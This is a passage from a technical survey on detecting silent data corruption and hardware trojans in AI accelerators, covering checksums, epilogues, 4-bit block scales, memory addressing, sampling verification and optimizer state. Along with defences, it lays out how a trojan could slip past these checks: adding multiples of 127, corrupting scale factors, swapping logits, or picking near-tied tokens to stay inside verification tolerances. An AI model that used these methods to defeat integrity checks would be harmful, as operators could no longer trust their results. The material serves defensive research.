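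The choice of 127 suits random faults. A bit flip in an accumulator changes its value by a power of two, which is never a multiple of 127, and the check detected all 2,800 such flips. It detected 2,663 of 2,800 flips in the stored weights (95.1%). The input multiplies an error in a weight, so an input of 127 or 254 hides the error. An input of 0 also hides it but leaves the output correct.

A trojan could add multiples of 127. Adding 1,270 to the first accumulator in the example would raise the output from 27 to 53 without changing the remainder.

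*Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi, 2026) closes this gap with a method called SProbe. SProbe weights the columns of the product by powers of a number drawn at random after the multiplication, then compares the weighted sums with predictions from the inputs. It does this three times, using remainders modulo the prime 2⁶¹ − 1. For matrices with 16,384 columns, the probability of missing an error is below 2⁻¹⁴¹, whatever the pattern of errors. The comparison has no tolerance, so small errors can't go undetected by falling within one.

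On an H100, the check took three times as long as the multiplication at a matrix size of 1,024, 49% as long at 16,384, and 11% as long at 65,536. Four-bit integers use the same 32-bit accumulators, so their checks take the same time. In the same study, a plain checksum fused into the multiplication added no measurable time, but it misses the same errors as other plain checksums.

SProbe reduced the text generation speed of an 8-billion-parameter medical language model by 30%, mostly because the prototype made the main processor wait after every matrix product. Both versions, with and without SProbe, probably wrote their accumulators to memory. If so, the 30% doesn't include the slowdown from giving up a fused epilogue.

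SProbe's random weights protect the matrix product against deliberately chosen errors, but they don't cover the epilogue. An attacker would therefore do better to tamper with the scale factor that is later applied to the accumulators.

### How rescaling hides and limits errors

Most accumulator bits matter little once the epilogue has scaled the value down. Napolean and colleagues flipped single accumulator bits in the medical model while it answered exam questions. Flips in the lower 24 bits never changed the generated text. Flips in the top eight bits changed the text in 84.9% of trials but changed the chosen answer in only 5.8%.

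Flipping bit 30 of the first accumulator in the table adds more than a billion to it, but the output rises only from 27 to 127 because it is clipped. In the parts of a language model with 8-bit outputs, Xie and colleagues found that a few huge errors or many tiny ones did little harm, while a moderate number of medium-sized errors did much more. Tests that flip one high bit at a time can therefore make an 8-bit network look safer than it would be against an attacker who chooses the size and number of errors.

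### Repeating the epilogue

Sharif, Mueller-Gritschneder and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Software-Implemented HW Fault Tolerance for TinyML Inference in Safety-critical Applications*, measured the damage an unchecked epilogue can do. They work on TinyML, small neural networks that run on cheap microcontrollers such as those in drones. Range checks help little there because 8-bit activations already fill the whole range from −128 to 127.

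Each run simulated a RISC-V processor and flipped one random register bit, with 200,000 runs for each version of each network. The table shows how often faults in the convolution layers silently corrupted the network's output, along with the overhead for those layers.

| Network | No checks | Convolution checksum | Checksum and repeated epilogue | Overhead, checksum only | Overhead, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
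| Speech recognition | 13.98% | 1.31% | 0.025% | 3.4% | 13.8% |
| Video recognition | 10.46% | 1.11% | 0.027% | 3.6% | 17.9% |
| Image classification | 26.97% | 1.89% | 0.082% | 4.7% | 10.5% |

All the corruption that remained after the convolution checksum, 7% to 11% of the original total, came from the epilogue. The epilogue's small share of running time, which Li and colleagues relied on, may therefore understate its share of the damage, although their hardware and networks were very different.

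The repeated epilogue copies each accumulator, runs both copies through all the steps and compares the results. Repetition alone would miss an error in something both copies use, so the method, called EPI, adds other tests:

- After storing an output, it reads the value back through a second copy of the memory address and compares it with the duplicate result.
- It adds up the address offsets of all the stores and compares the total with the known correct one.
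- It keeps spare copies of the layer's constants and compares them with the originals at the end.
- It sets a flag when the layer finishes, which reveals a function that returned too early.

This added more work than the convolution checksum did, even though the epilogue is a small part of the computation. A microcontroller runs one instruction at a time, and its small layers do relatively little arithmetic per output. Repeating a few final steps should add much less overhead on a GPU, where a large matrix product may need thousands of multiplications for each output. EPI still added less overhead than duplicating every epilogue instruction with a general compiler technique, which brought the overhead to between 13.6% and 25.1%.

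A lower-overhead variant protects only against wrong classifications. Across the three networks, it cut total overhead from 14–25% to 6–13% and kept wrong classifications below 0.005%. Silent corruption of the output scores rose to 0.95–1.53%, close to the rates with no epilogue protection. The description of which parts the variant disables is inconsistent, but it probably drops the repeated calculation and keeps the tests on constants.

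Like any repetition on the same hardware, EPI can miss a fault that affects both runs.

### Block scales in 4-bit formats

In the schemes above, one scale usually covers a whole row, column or tensor. Four-bit formats represent so few values that they need a scale for every small block. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes MXFP4, in which 32 numbers share one 8-bit scale. The scale is a power of two, and each 4-bit element is 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6. NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and adds a 32-bit scale for the whole tensor. According to *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), its block scales also have fraction bits, so the largest number in a block can be scaled close to 6. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips support both formats (*M2XFP*, 2026).

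The hardware derives the scale from the largest number in the block. The MXFP4 accelerator in *Quantifying the Effect of HCLs on a Fixed-Microarchitecture MXFP4 Accelerator* (2026) finds this number by comparing the 32 exponents in pairs and keeping the larger of each pair until one remains. One wrong comparison can therefore set the wrong scale for all 32 numbers.

Take a block whose largest numbers are 12, 6.2, 3 and −0.9. The usual rule gives a scale of 2. Dividing by it and rounding gives 6, 3, 1.5 and −0.5, which stand for 12, 6, 3 and −1. Whether a matrix checksum detects a wrong scale depends on where the error occurs:

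| Error | Numbers after decoding | Does a matrix checksum detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12, 6, 3, −1 | – |
| Quantizer picks a scale of 1 | 6, 6, 3, −1 | No, the product starts from these numbers |
| Quantizer picks a scale of 8 | 12, 8, 4, 0 | No, for the same reason |
| Stored scale changes from 2 to 4 | 24, 12, 6, −2 | Only if the checksum or a copy of the scale predates the change |
| Matrix circuit applies 4 instead of 2 | 24, 12, 6, −2 | Yes, if the checker applies the correct scale itself |

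When the quantizer picks the wrong scale but the decoder uses the same one, most of the error cancels and only clipping or lost precision remains. A scale that changes after quantization causes far larger errors. Flipping the lowest bit of an MXFP4 scale doubles or halves every value in the block, and flipping the highest bit changes them by a factor of 2¹²⁸.

Published checksum schemes do not appear to cover block scales. The check that Li and colleagues designed for embedding lookups handles a scale for each table row, but it uses the same stored scale on both sides of the comparison, so it misses a corrupted scale. *Rotated Robustness* (2026), which presents a defense against bit-flip attacks on stored weights, describes scales as a separate target that existing protections don't secure well enough, and its own defense does not cover them.

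*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the small tensors that quantized models keep at high precision. The attacker flips bits in memory without needing to know the parameter values. When the attacker could place the flips freely, at least 81.5% of runs on each of ten models ended with accuracy no better than guessing, and the median successful run needed at most 24 flips. A hardware trojan that instead changed the same values on their way to the arithmetic circuits could have a similar effect.

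Some simple checks would help, although they are derived from the format and have no published tests. Under the usual MXFP4 rule, the largest element of any nonzero block must be 4 or 6. If it is smaller, the scale is too large, as in the table's third row, where the largest element is 1.5. The test misses a scale that is too small, because clipping also produces a 6, and it misses any change after quantization. A second copy of each scale would reveal later changes to it. This would increase storage by about 6% for MXFP4, from 4.25 to 4.5 bits per number, and by about 11% for NVFP4.

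MXFP4 may also allow exact checksums. Rhyner and colleagues found that 99.2% of matrix outputs in a training run needed no more than the 24 significant bits of a 32-bit accumulator, so their terms could be added in any order without rounding. A checksum in sufficiently wide arithmetic could verify these outputs without a tolerance, as with 8-bit integers. Their method, CertiSum, uses this property to make results reproducible rather than to detect faults. It recomputes the remaining outputs exactly, and over 200 training steps of a model with 8 billion parameters it produced identical bits on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs.

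An operator could use that to run the same step on both vendors' chips and compare the results bit for bit. The comparison would cover the scales, rounding and clipping as well as the matrix products, and a trojan in one vendor's chip would be unlikely to have an exact counterpart in the other's. The operator would have to run the step twice and use the exact arithmetic, which lengthened training steps by 11.8% to 60.5% for larger inputs on the AMD hardware.

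## Data layout, indexing and selection

Unlike rounding and clipping, some steps move numbers or choose between them without changing their values. Examples include transposing a matrix, looking up a token's row in a table, sending a token to an expert and picking the next token. A plain checksum is a poor test of these steps because a sum does not depend on order. For example, [1, 5, 2] and [5, 1, 2] both sum to 8.

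### Checking a rearrangement

Weighted checksums, which can locate an error in a matrix product, also detect values in the wrong order. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, the lists (1, 5, 2) and (5, 1, 2) give 1 + 10 + 6 = 17 and 5 + 2 + 6 = 13.

Rearranging numbers is a linear operation, so a checker can predict the weighted sum of the result from the input. Suppose a step should reverse [1, 5, 2]. With weights 1, 2 and 3, the correct output, [2, 5, 1], has a weighted sum of 15. Applying the weights to the input in reverse order gives 3 × 1 + 2 × 5 + 1 × 2, which is also 15. For a transpose, the checker swaps the row weights and the column weights.

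Many programs copy the input of a convolution into overlapping patches so that a matrix product can compute the result. With a filter of width 2, [1, 5, 2, 4] becomes [1, 5], [5, 2] and [2, 4]. The sum of the patches should equal the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by the number of times it should appear. Here the patches sum to 19, which matches 1 + 2 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 4 = 19. Swapping two values in the patches doesn't change their sum, so position weights are useful here too.

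None of these steps rounds values, so a checker can treat the bits of each floating-point number as an integer, add up the integers and compare the sums exactly. Flipping even the lowest bit of one number changes the sum.

Fixed position weights can still miss a reordering. For example, [1, 3, 2] and [2, 1, 3] both sum to 6, and both sum to 13 when weighted by position. If the checker draws random weights after the move, such matches become very unlikely, even when an attacker chooses the new order. The checker also needs its own description of the correct arrangement, because if it reads the same wrong list of positions as the step it checks, its prediction will match the wrong result.

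### Error-correcting memory and wrong addresses

Error-correcting memory stores a few extra bits with each block of data. According to *Cerberus* (2026), the most common code for main memory corrects any single flipped bit and detects any two. With three or more flips, the decoder may "correct" the data to the wrong value, or it may find no error because the flips have turned one valid codeword (the data plus the extra bits) into another. Current DRAM, the usual type of main memory, combines three layers of such codes.

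These codes protect the stored bits but may not protect the address. If the memory receives the wrong address during a read, it returns a valid codeword from the wrong place, and the decoder finds no error. *Addressing multiple bit/symbol errors in DRAM subsystem* (2019) proposes storing a 32-bit hash computed from both the data and their address. The memory controller can then detect the mismatch by recomputing the hash with the address it requested.

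An address error during a write puts data in the wrong place. DDR4 memory adds a parity check for commands and addresses, but a parity bit misses any even number of flips. *All-Inclusive ECC* (Kim, Sullivan and colleagues, 2016) describes the clock, control, command and address signals as weakly protected or even unprotected, and presents a scheme that detects nearly 100% of errors in them.

Such schemes check only that the memory used the address the controller requested. If a faulty GPU circuit calculates the wrong address, the controller requests that address and the hash still matches.

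### Embedding lookups and the key-value cache

An embedding lookup reads one row of a large table for each token. A checker can detect a wrong row by comparing the row's checksum with a stored one, as long as it uses its own copy of the token number to look up the stored checksum. The checksum should depend on the order of the values in the row. If the rows for two tokens were [1, 5, 2] and [5, 1, 2], a plain sum would be 8 for both, so the checker would miss a swap between them.

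During text generation, each new token attends to the keys and values of earlier tokens, which the program reads from a cache. Programs often store this cache in scattered blocks and keep a table of the blocks' locations. An error in the table can make the program load keys and values from another part of the text, or from another user's conversation. The check by Dai and colleagues would miss this error, because their kernel computes its key checksum from the keys it has loaded, and attention runs correctly on that wrong data.

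A running sum of the keys could catch the error. Whenever the program adds a token to the cache, it also adds that token's key to the running sum, which it stores separately from the cache. The unscaled scores for a query should then add up to the product of the query and the running sum. With single numbers in place of vectors, a query of 2 and keys of 1 and 3 give scores of 2 and 6, which sum to 2 × 4 = 8. If the kernel reads a key of 5 instead of 3, the scores sum to 12 instead of 8. This check follows from linearity and does not come from a published scheme.

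If the keys in the cache already contain the position information, swapping two tokens' keys and values together changes the output only through rounding. Swapping only the values can change it much more. For example, with attention weights of 0.73 and 0.27, values of 10 and 20 give an output of 12.7, but swapping the values gives 17.3. The values sum to 30 in either order, so a check on them must weight each value by its position to detect the swap.

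### Checksums that travel with a tensor

The running key sum works because the program computes it before the data go into memory. Similarly, the step that produces any tensor can compute a checksum before writing the data, and the step that uses the tensor can check what it reads against that checksum. This comparison covers storage, transport and addressing.

*FT-CNN* (2020) computes checksums of a convolution's inputs and filters before the convolution starts, so a memory error that corrupts either of them during the convolution does not affect the checksums.

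The data a check protects depends on which checksums it uses. In the convolution checks by Hari and colleagues, a filter checksum protects the storage and transport of the filters but not of the inputs. An input checksum does the reverse, and using both checksums protects the filters and the inputs.

In the simplest version, a separate program reads the inputs from memory and computes the checksum just before the convolution, so the check misses any error that occurred between the previous layer's calculation and that read. The version that repeats the epilogue avoids this problem because it computes the checksum before the values leave the chip.

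### A trojan that replaces weights as they load

In *Evil from Within* (ACSAC security conference, 2024), Warnecke, Speith and colleagues demonstrated a trojan in the load engine of the Xilinx Vitis AI DPU, a commercial accelerator design for reconfigurable chips. The load engine copies weights and inputs from shared memory into the accelerator's own memory, and the trojan exploits this transfer.

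The accelerator ran a model that recognizes traffic signs. The trojan replaced 30 of the model's weights before computation began. The model then classified stop signs as "right of way" when the image contained a certain pattern covering 6.25% of its area.

The attack had a success rate of 78.15%. Replacing more weights raised this to about 83% at most. Overall accuracy on the test images stayed at around 94%, about the same as the original model's after conversion to 8-bit numbers. The trojan increased the size of the accelerator's circuit by 0.24% and added no running time.

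The attacker needs access twice, first to the design or the factory to insert the circuit, and later to the finished device to obtain the model and load the replacement weights. Warnecke and colleagues consider this realistic for nation-states and multinational corporations. Because the attacker loads the weights later, the attack can target a model that did not exist when the factory made the chip.

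Checks on the stored model find nothing, because the copy outside the accelerator never changes. A cryptographic hash of the model file still matches.

A matrix checksum can also pass when the accelerator multiplies correctly but uses the wrong weights. In the earlier example, A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]. Suppose B holds the weights and a trojan changes the 6 to 9. If the checker adds up each row of B after loading, it gets 14 and 15 and predicts a total of 4 × 14 + 6 × 15 = 146. The product of A and the altered B is [[19, 25], [43, 59]], which also sums to 146.

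Checksums prepared outside the chip would catch this. If the model's owner computes the row sums from the original weights, the sums are 11 and 15, the predicted total is 134, and the check fails. Hari and colleagues already prepare their filter checksums this way, but tested them only against random faults.

An attacker who knew about the offline sums could still get around them. If the sums pass through the same load engine as the weights, the trojan can replace both. It can also change the weights in a row without changing their sum. For example, the first row of B would still sum to 11 if it became [2, 9] instead of [5, 6].

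Secret random weights in the offline sums would make cancellation very unlikely. A trusted processor would have to do the comparison to keep these weights secret from the accelerator. That processor would need the exact matrix product, but many accelerators output only the rounded results of the epilogue.

Warnecke and colleagues suggest comparing many of the accelerator's outputs with those of the quantized model running in software. Comparing only the predicted signs would reveal little unless the test images contained the pattern. Raw scores should work better, because the replaced weights are in use for every image and integer arithmetic adds no rounding noise of its own. They also suggest shuffling the order in which the software sends the weights, which would keep the trojan from finding the weights it should replace but would not reveal the trojan.

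Das, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference*, propose putting a trusted reconfigurable circuit inside the accelerator to monitor control flow and data such as quantization scales at run time. They rate its security and cost only as low, medium or high, and do not measure what it would detect.

### Checking a maximum and expert routing

A model that always picks the most likely token uses argmax, which returns the position of the largest logit. A checker can verify the result by confirming that the list of logits contains the claimed maximum at the reported position and that no other logit exceeds it. For [1, 5, 2], a claimed maximum of 7 fails because it is not in the list, and a claimed maximum of 2 fails because 5 exceeds it.

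This takes about as many comparisons as finding the maximum again, but the comparisons don't depend on each other, so they can run in any order and on different circuits. The tests don't suit the row maximum in fused attention, because the kernel discards the earlier scores before computing the final maximum.

The same idea applies to expert routing. If a router picks 8 of 128 experts, the lowest chosen score must be at least as high as every rejected score. The checker doesn't need to sort the scores. It needs 7 comparisons to find the lowest chosen score and 120 to compare it with the rejected ones. It must also confirm that the 8 chosen experts are all different, since a faulty router could list one twice.

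The program must then send each token to its experts and return the results to the right place. If it sends the token and expert numbers with each vector, the receiving step can compare them with the router's list.

Selection errors happen in practice, although the best-documented case came from software. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a compiler bug that affected how its Claude models chose tokens on Google's TPU chips. To save time, the program used an approximate search for the most probable tokens. The approximation should have affected only unlikely tokens, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it sometimes dropped the most probable one. Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Comparing the probabilities of the chosen and rejected tokens would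 have detected the missing token.

In an earlier form of this problem, which Anthropic found in December 2024, the most probable token sometimes disappeared because different steps compared probabilities at different precisions and got different maximums. A checker could raise false alarms for the same reason if it uses a different precision from the selection step. For example, 5.00 and 5.01 round to the same number in BF16, so either could be selected as the maximum.

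These tests check which token was chosen, but not whether the scores are correct. If a trojan swaps two logits before the argmax, as one published trojan does, the wrong token can have the highest score and pass both tests. The swap also leaves the sum of the logits unchanged.

### Verifying random sampling

Language models often choose the next token at random, weighted by probability, so a wrong token can look plausible. A checker has to reproduce the choice to verify it.

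*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) treats sampling as a deterministic function of the probabilities, the token's position and a seed, the number that determines the random sequence. One common method generates a number u between 0 and 1, then adds up the probabilities in order and picks the first token at which the total exceeds u. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the running totals are 0.5, 0.8 and 1, so the method picks the second token when u is 0.6. If a fault changes u to 0.9, it picks the third. That token would have been correct with another seed, so only a checker that knows the seed can detect the error.

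The other method adds random noise to the logarithm of each probability and picks the token with the highest total. The printed algorithm adds the noise to the probability itself, but the explanation correctly uses the logarithm. This turns sampling into a search for a maximum, so the checker can apply the two maximum tests once it has the right noise and logits.

To check a sampled token, a verifier needs the seed, the token's position, the temperature (which sets how random the choice is), any rules that exclude unlikely tokens, and a trusted copy of the model. It must also allow for small rounding differences between runs. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt gave 80 different outputs even without random sampling.

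Once two generated texts differ in one token, the rest can diverge. Karvonen and colleagues avoid this by feeding the provider's finished text into the trusted model. The model then recomputes the logits for all positions in parallel, often at 3 to 5 times the throughput of generating the text.

For each token, the verifier measures how far the provider's choice falls behind its own:

δ = (ℓ_v + T × g_v) − (ℓ_p + T × g_p),

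where ℓ is a logit, g is the noise from the shared seed and T is the temperature. The subscript v marks the verifier's choice and p the provider's. Suppose the logits are 2.0, 1.5 and 0, the noise is 0.1, 0.9 and −0.3, and T is 1. The totals are 2.1, 2.4 and −0.3, so the verifier picks the second token. A provider that returned the first token would get δ = 0.3, which numerical differences might explain if they were unusually large. The third token would give δ = 2.7.

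In experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. To simulate a sampling bug, they made the sampler choose 1% of tokens at random from the 2 or 32 most likely candidates, ignoring the logits. The average score detected both versions of the bug in Llama 3.1 8B after a modest number of tokens, but in Qwen3-30B-A3B it failed to distinguish the two-token version from harmless differences between GPUs. Giving more weight to rare large deviations fixed this.

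These tests combine evidence from many tokens, so they are better at detecting persistent faults than a trojan that changes one token at a critical moment. The trojan could act only when two tokens have nearly equal totals and pick the wrong one, which would keep δ within the normal range. Rinberg and colleagues estimate how much information an attacker could hide in such choices. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, their detector would slow the theft of model weights by a factor of more than 200. This slowdown is useful against theft, but a trojan that only has to change one word needs very few such choices.

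Other methods compare fingerprints of the model's internal activations instead of its tokens. Karvonen and colleagues point out that these methods cannot verify sampling, because a provider could write any text, run the model on it and submit matching fingerprints.

Removing the numerical differences would allow an exact comparison. *LLM-42* (2026) checks generated tokens using a consistent order of calculation and goes back when it finds a mismatch. *EigenAI* (2026) fixes the order from the start and records the seed and sampling settings in a receipt. In its developers' test, 10,000 runs on two H100 machines matched bit for bit. Logits from an A100 and an H100 still differed by about 10⁻⁷, so the verifier needs the same type of GPU as the provider. But two GPUs of the same type could contain the same trojan and produce the same wrong token. Comparing different types of chip would again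 need a tolerance, unless both used exact arithmetic as in CertiSum.

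## Optimizer updates and training state

A wrongly chosen token affects one response, but an error in training can last much longer. The optimizer writes its results into the weights and its record of past gradients, and the next step starts from both.

The table gives the update rules of three optimizers: stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, the oldest of the three; AdamW, a common choice for language models; and Muon, a newer method for weight matrices. Here g is the gradient, w the weights and η the learning rate, which sets the step size. The AdamW rules follow *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026).

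| Optimizer | Rule | Does a checksum carry through? |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum SGD | m ← βm + g | Yes |
| | w ← w − ηm | Yes |
| AdamW | m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g | Yes |
| | v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g² | Yes, given the sum of squared gradients |
| | u = m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) | No |
| | w ← w − η(u + λw) | Yes, given the sum of u |
| Muon | M ← βM + G | Yes |
| | X = M / ‖M‖ | Yes, given the norm ‖M‖ |
| | X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X, several times | Yes, with matrix checksums |
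| | W ← W − ηX | Yes |

### Momentum SGD

Both update rules in momentum SGD are linear, so a checker can predict the sums of the new momentum and weights from the sums of the inputs. Suppose the momentum is [1, 2], the gradient is [3, −1] and β = 0.9. The new momentum is [3.9, 0.8], which sums to 4.7, matching the prediction of 0.9 × 3 + 2. With weights of [10, 20] and η = 0.1, the new weights are [9.61, 19.92], which sum to 29.53, matching the prediction of 30 − 0.1 × 4.7.

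As with normalization, a check inside the same kernel requires only a few additions per weight and almost no extra memory traffic. If the checker keeps the sums from one step to the next, it also detects changes to the stored values between steps.

Rounding can break the relation for the weights. Neighboring BF16 numbers near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so an update of 0.00001 leaves a weight of that size unchanged, while the predicted sum still changes. Training programs often keep a 32-bit copy of the weights to avoid losing small updates, and the check should use that copy.

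### AdamW

AdamW keeps two averages for every weight. The first moment m averages recent gradients, and the second moment v averages their squares. The hats in the table mark a correction for the first steps of training, when both averages are still close to their starting value of zero.

The check on v needs the sum of squared gradients, which most training programs already compute. Gradient clipping uses the length of the whole gradient, ‖G‖, and ‖G‖² is the sum of the squares. If clipping multiplies every gradient by a factor c, the second moments of all weights together should satisfy

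sum of new v = β₂ × (sum of old v) + (1 − β₂) × c²‖G‖².

This check follows from the formulas and has no published test. It misses gradients that were already wrong when the program computed their length.

Because each update divides the first moment m by √v, where v is the second moment, the sums of m and v don't determine the sum of the updates. For example, suppose two parameters each have a first moment of 2. If their second moments are 1 and 9, the updates are 2 and 0.67, which sum to 2.67. If their second moments are both 5, the updates sum to 1.79, although the sums of m and v are the same.

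A checker can still verify each division without repeating it. If we ignore the tiny constant ε, a correct update u satisfies u²v = m². For m = 2 and v = 9, u is about 0.67, and 0.67² × 9 is about 4, which matches m². This test uses multiplications instead of a square root and a division, so a defect in the special function unit would not affect both sides. The checker also has to compare the signs of u and m, because squaring removes them.

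### Muon

Muon operates on the momentum of a weight matrix as a whole. A matrix stretches vectors by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values measure these amounts. Muon moves all the singular values close to 1, so the update has about the same strength in every direction.

It does this by applying a polynomial several times. In the simplest version, with a = 1.5, b = −0.5 and c = 0, each application changes a singular value s to 1.5s − 0.5s³. Four applications take a value of 0.5 to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 1.00. Since the polynomial consists of matrix products and scaled additions, matrix checksums can cover it with their usual small amount of extra computation. For X = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], the column sums are 4 and 6, so the elements of XXᵀ should add up to 4² + 6² = 52, and they do.

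The norm ‖M‖ is a shared intermediate. If it comes out twice too large, the iterations correct most of the error because they still push the singular values toward 1. If it comes out far too small, the singular values diverge. One that starts at 3 becomes −9 and then 351, which any range check would catch.

Testing whether the singular values of the finished update are near 1 would be a weak check by itself, because reversing the sign of every element leaves them unchanged but moves the weights in the wrong direction. Programs that use Muon for the large weight matrices usually still use AdamW for embeddings and normalization scales, so AdamW needs checking too.

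### How long a stored error lasts

Suppose a fault makes AdamW's second moment for one weight 100 times too small. The update divides by the square root of the second moment, so the next step for that weight is about 10 times too large. With β₂ = 0.999, each update keeps 99.9% of the old value, so the stored error fades over roughly 1,000 steps. The table shows step sizes relative to their correct values, assuming that typical gradients stay the same.

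| Steps after the error | Second moment 100 times too small | Second moment 100 times too large |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 3.1 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 0.16 |
| 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

When v is too small, new gradients soon restore it, but the weight still moves an extra distance equal to about 1,200 normal steps if the gradient keeps pointing the same way. When v is too large, the weight barely changes for thousands of steps, because v is still twice its correct value even after the error has decayed to 1% of its original size.

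The first moment recovers much faster. β₁ is usually 0.9, so an error shrinks to about a third in 10 steps. An error in the weight itself doesn't fade automatically. Weight decay, the λw term, pulls weights toward zero, but with the settings Altenbernd and colleagues used for their largest model, it removes at most two millionths of a weight's value per step. Any further correction has to come from the gradients.

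### Simulated faults in a training accelerator

*Resilient Deep Learning Accelerators* (Yi He, 2023), which includes joint work with Google engineers, reports the largest set of experiments on this subject. The experiments simulated more than 2.9 million faults in ten training setups, mostly image networks but also a translation transformer. Each fault flipped one flip-flop (a one-bit storage cell) for one clock cycle. The simulation followed the circuit design of NVDLA, an open NVIDIA accelerator, and the training ran on Google's TPUs.

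Depending on the setup, 82.3% to 90.3% of the faults hardly changed the final accuracy, and often raised it slightly. The rest caused infinities, NaNs or a lasting loss of accuracy. In one pattern, which engineers later observed in real data centers, training accuracy declined over 10 to 100 steps and then stayed low.

This slow decline required very large values in the optimizer's history, between about 10⁸ and 10¹⁹, and an optimizer that divides by that history. The AdamW formulas show why. Suppose normal gradients have a size of 1 and a fault produces a single gradient of 10¹⁰. The first moment becomes 10⁹ and the square root of the second moment becomes about 3 × 10⁸, so the step is only about 3 times its normal size. But the first moment keeps pushing the weight in the wrong direction for the next few dozen steps. After that, the second moment is still so large that the weight practically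 stops moving for about 39,000 steps.

Batch normalization also keeps a history, because the variance it saves for inference is a running average. Some faults made this average huge, so test accuracy fell while training accuracy looked normal. Yi He observed this only in a setup where the average changed unusually slowly. Layer normalization and RMS normalization keep no running statistics, so in most language models only the optimizer's history can carry an error this way.

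Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits in the inputs of matrix multiplications while training language models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters on one GPU. Faults in the backward pass did far more damage than faults in the forward pass. Without gradient clipping, one corrupted gradient drove second moments to infinity, which made the updates zero and stopped training.

Clipping prevented this, but if the computed length of the gradient is infinite, the clipping factor is zero and the program discards the whole gradient. This can happen even when every value in the gradient is finite, because computing the length involves squaring the values, and the square of 10²⁰ is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number. When many devices add their gradients together, one such value can make the program discard all of their gradients for that step, and the optimizer then updates the weights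 using momentum alone.

A corrupted gradient can also do lasting damage to a single weight, even after clipping. In a model with a billion weights and a clipping limit of 1, a typical gradient is at most about 0.00003, but a corrupted one can be close to 1 after clipping. That makes the weight's second moment about a million times too large and its steps about 1,000 times too small.

Neither set of experiments provides much evidence about faults inside the optimizer's own arithmetic. Altenbernd and colleagues did not inject any there. Yi He considers a random fault during the weight update extremely unlikely because the update takes so little time. That argument doesn't apply to a permanent defect, or to a trojan whose designer can choose when it causes a fault.

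### Measurements on defective machines

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* studied real hardware defects. A cloud provider lent the researchers 15 machines that had failed its tests for silent corruption. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both. The software they used gives bit-identical results on healthy hardware, so any difference between the two machines came from the defect.

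The errors were usually small. When the researchers copied the correct weights to the defective machine after every step, the gradient deviated by at most 5.1% of its length, and on most machines it never deviated by more than 1%. Without this correction, the weights gradually drifted from those on the healthy machine, although the training loss looked identical. One machine worked correctly for about 450 steps before its weights began to drift.

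The drift may be harmless in itself. Its speed was similar on most machines even though their error rates differed greatly, which suggests that a small error only moves training onto a different path. After fine-tuning on question-answering tasks, most models from defective machines were about as accurate as the healthy ones. Their answers differed from the healthy model's no more than those of a model trained on the same data in a different order. But there were exceptions. On one machine, the loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning, and the finished model got every question on one test wrong.

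The researchers also added matrix checksums to the training program, but these raised frequent alarms on only one of the 15 machines. Altenbernd and colleagues take this as a sign that the faults were outside the matrix circuits, which would make the unchecked operations more important than their share of the arithmetic suggests. The original study offers that explanation and two others. The errors could have been too small for the worst-case threshold, or the slower program could have put less stress on the hardware and triggered fewer faults. The checksum test also used 32-bit arithmetic, which may have exercised different circuits from the BF16 of the other tests.

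In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's production cluster. Standard test programs missed more than 60% of them. The faults depended strongly on the data, so GPUs that passed general stress tests could still fail on particular training inputs. Some defects appeared only as the GPUs aged, so testing new hardware is not enough.

### Bounds on moments and updates

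Yi He proposes a check based on the finding about large histories. After each step, the program compares the optimizer's history with an upper bound of 20√n/b, where n is the number of terms summed to form a gradient and b is the batch size. If the gradients follow a normal distribution, the bound is at least 20 standard deviations. A second bound covers the running variance in batch normalization. The checks slowed training by 0.003% to 0.025%.

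Altenbernd and colleagues object that gradients in language-model training vary widely and can reach extreme values without any fault, so a fixed bound is hard to justify. The more serious weakness is that the check can miss large errors. The bounds for the history were between 21 and 85, while the second moment of a typical weight in a large model can be below 10⁻⁹. An error can multiply such a value by a billion and still pass. A second moment that is 100 times too small also passes because the check has no lower limit.

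Clipping gives a tighter upper bound that does not depend on the distribution of the gradients. If clipping limits the gradient's length to τ, the sum of the second moments over all weights can never exceed τ². The formulas also limit how large the first moment m can be relative to the second moment v. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, m² cannot exceed about 53v, whatever the gradients were. Checking this would catch a v that is much too small for its m. But for a weight whose gradients change sign at random, m² is typically only about 5% of v, so the check would usually miss the error unless v were about 1,000 times too small. Both bounds are derived here and untested.

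Altenbernd and colleagues monitor the size of the updates instead. For each group of weights, they take the root mean square of the updates, and they call the largest of these values R. The program recomputes a step if the change in R satisfies

|R_t − R_{t−1}| > μ / (α√ΔG),

where μ is the average change early in training, α sets the sensitivity and ΔG is the increase in the gradient's length since the previous step.

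The researchers tested the method with faults that struck once every 100 steps on average and lasted up to five steps. In the 60-million-parameter model, the faults raised the final loss from 3.50 to 3.61, and recomputation brought it back to 3.50. The two larger models also returned to their normal loss. The detector slowed training by about 1% or less. The test conditions favored the method, because the researchers switched the faults off during recomputation and chose bit positions that cause large errors.

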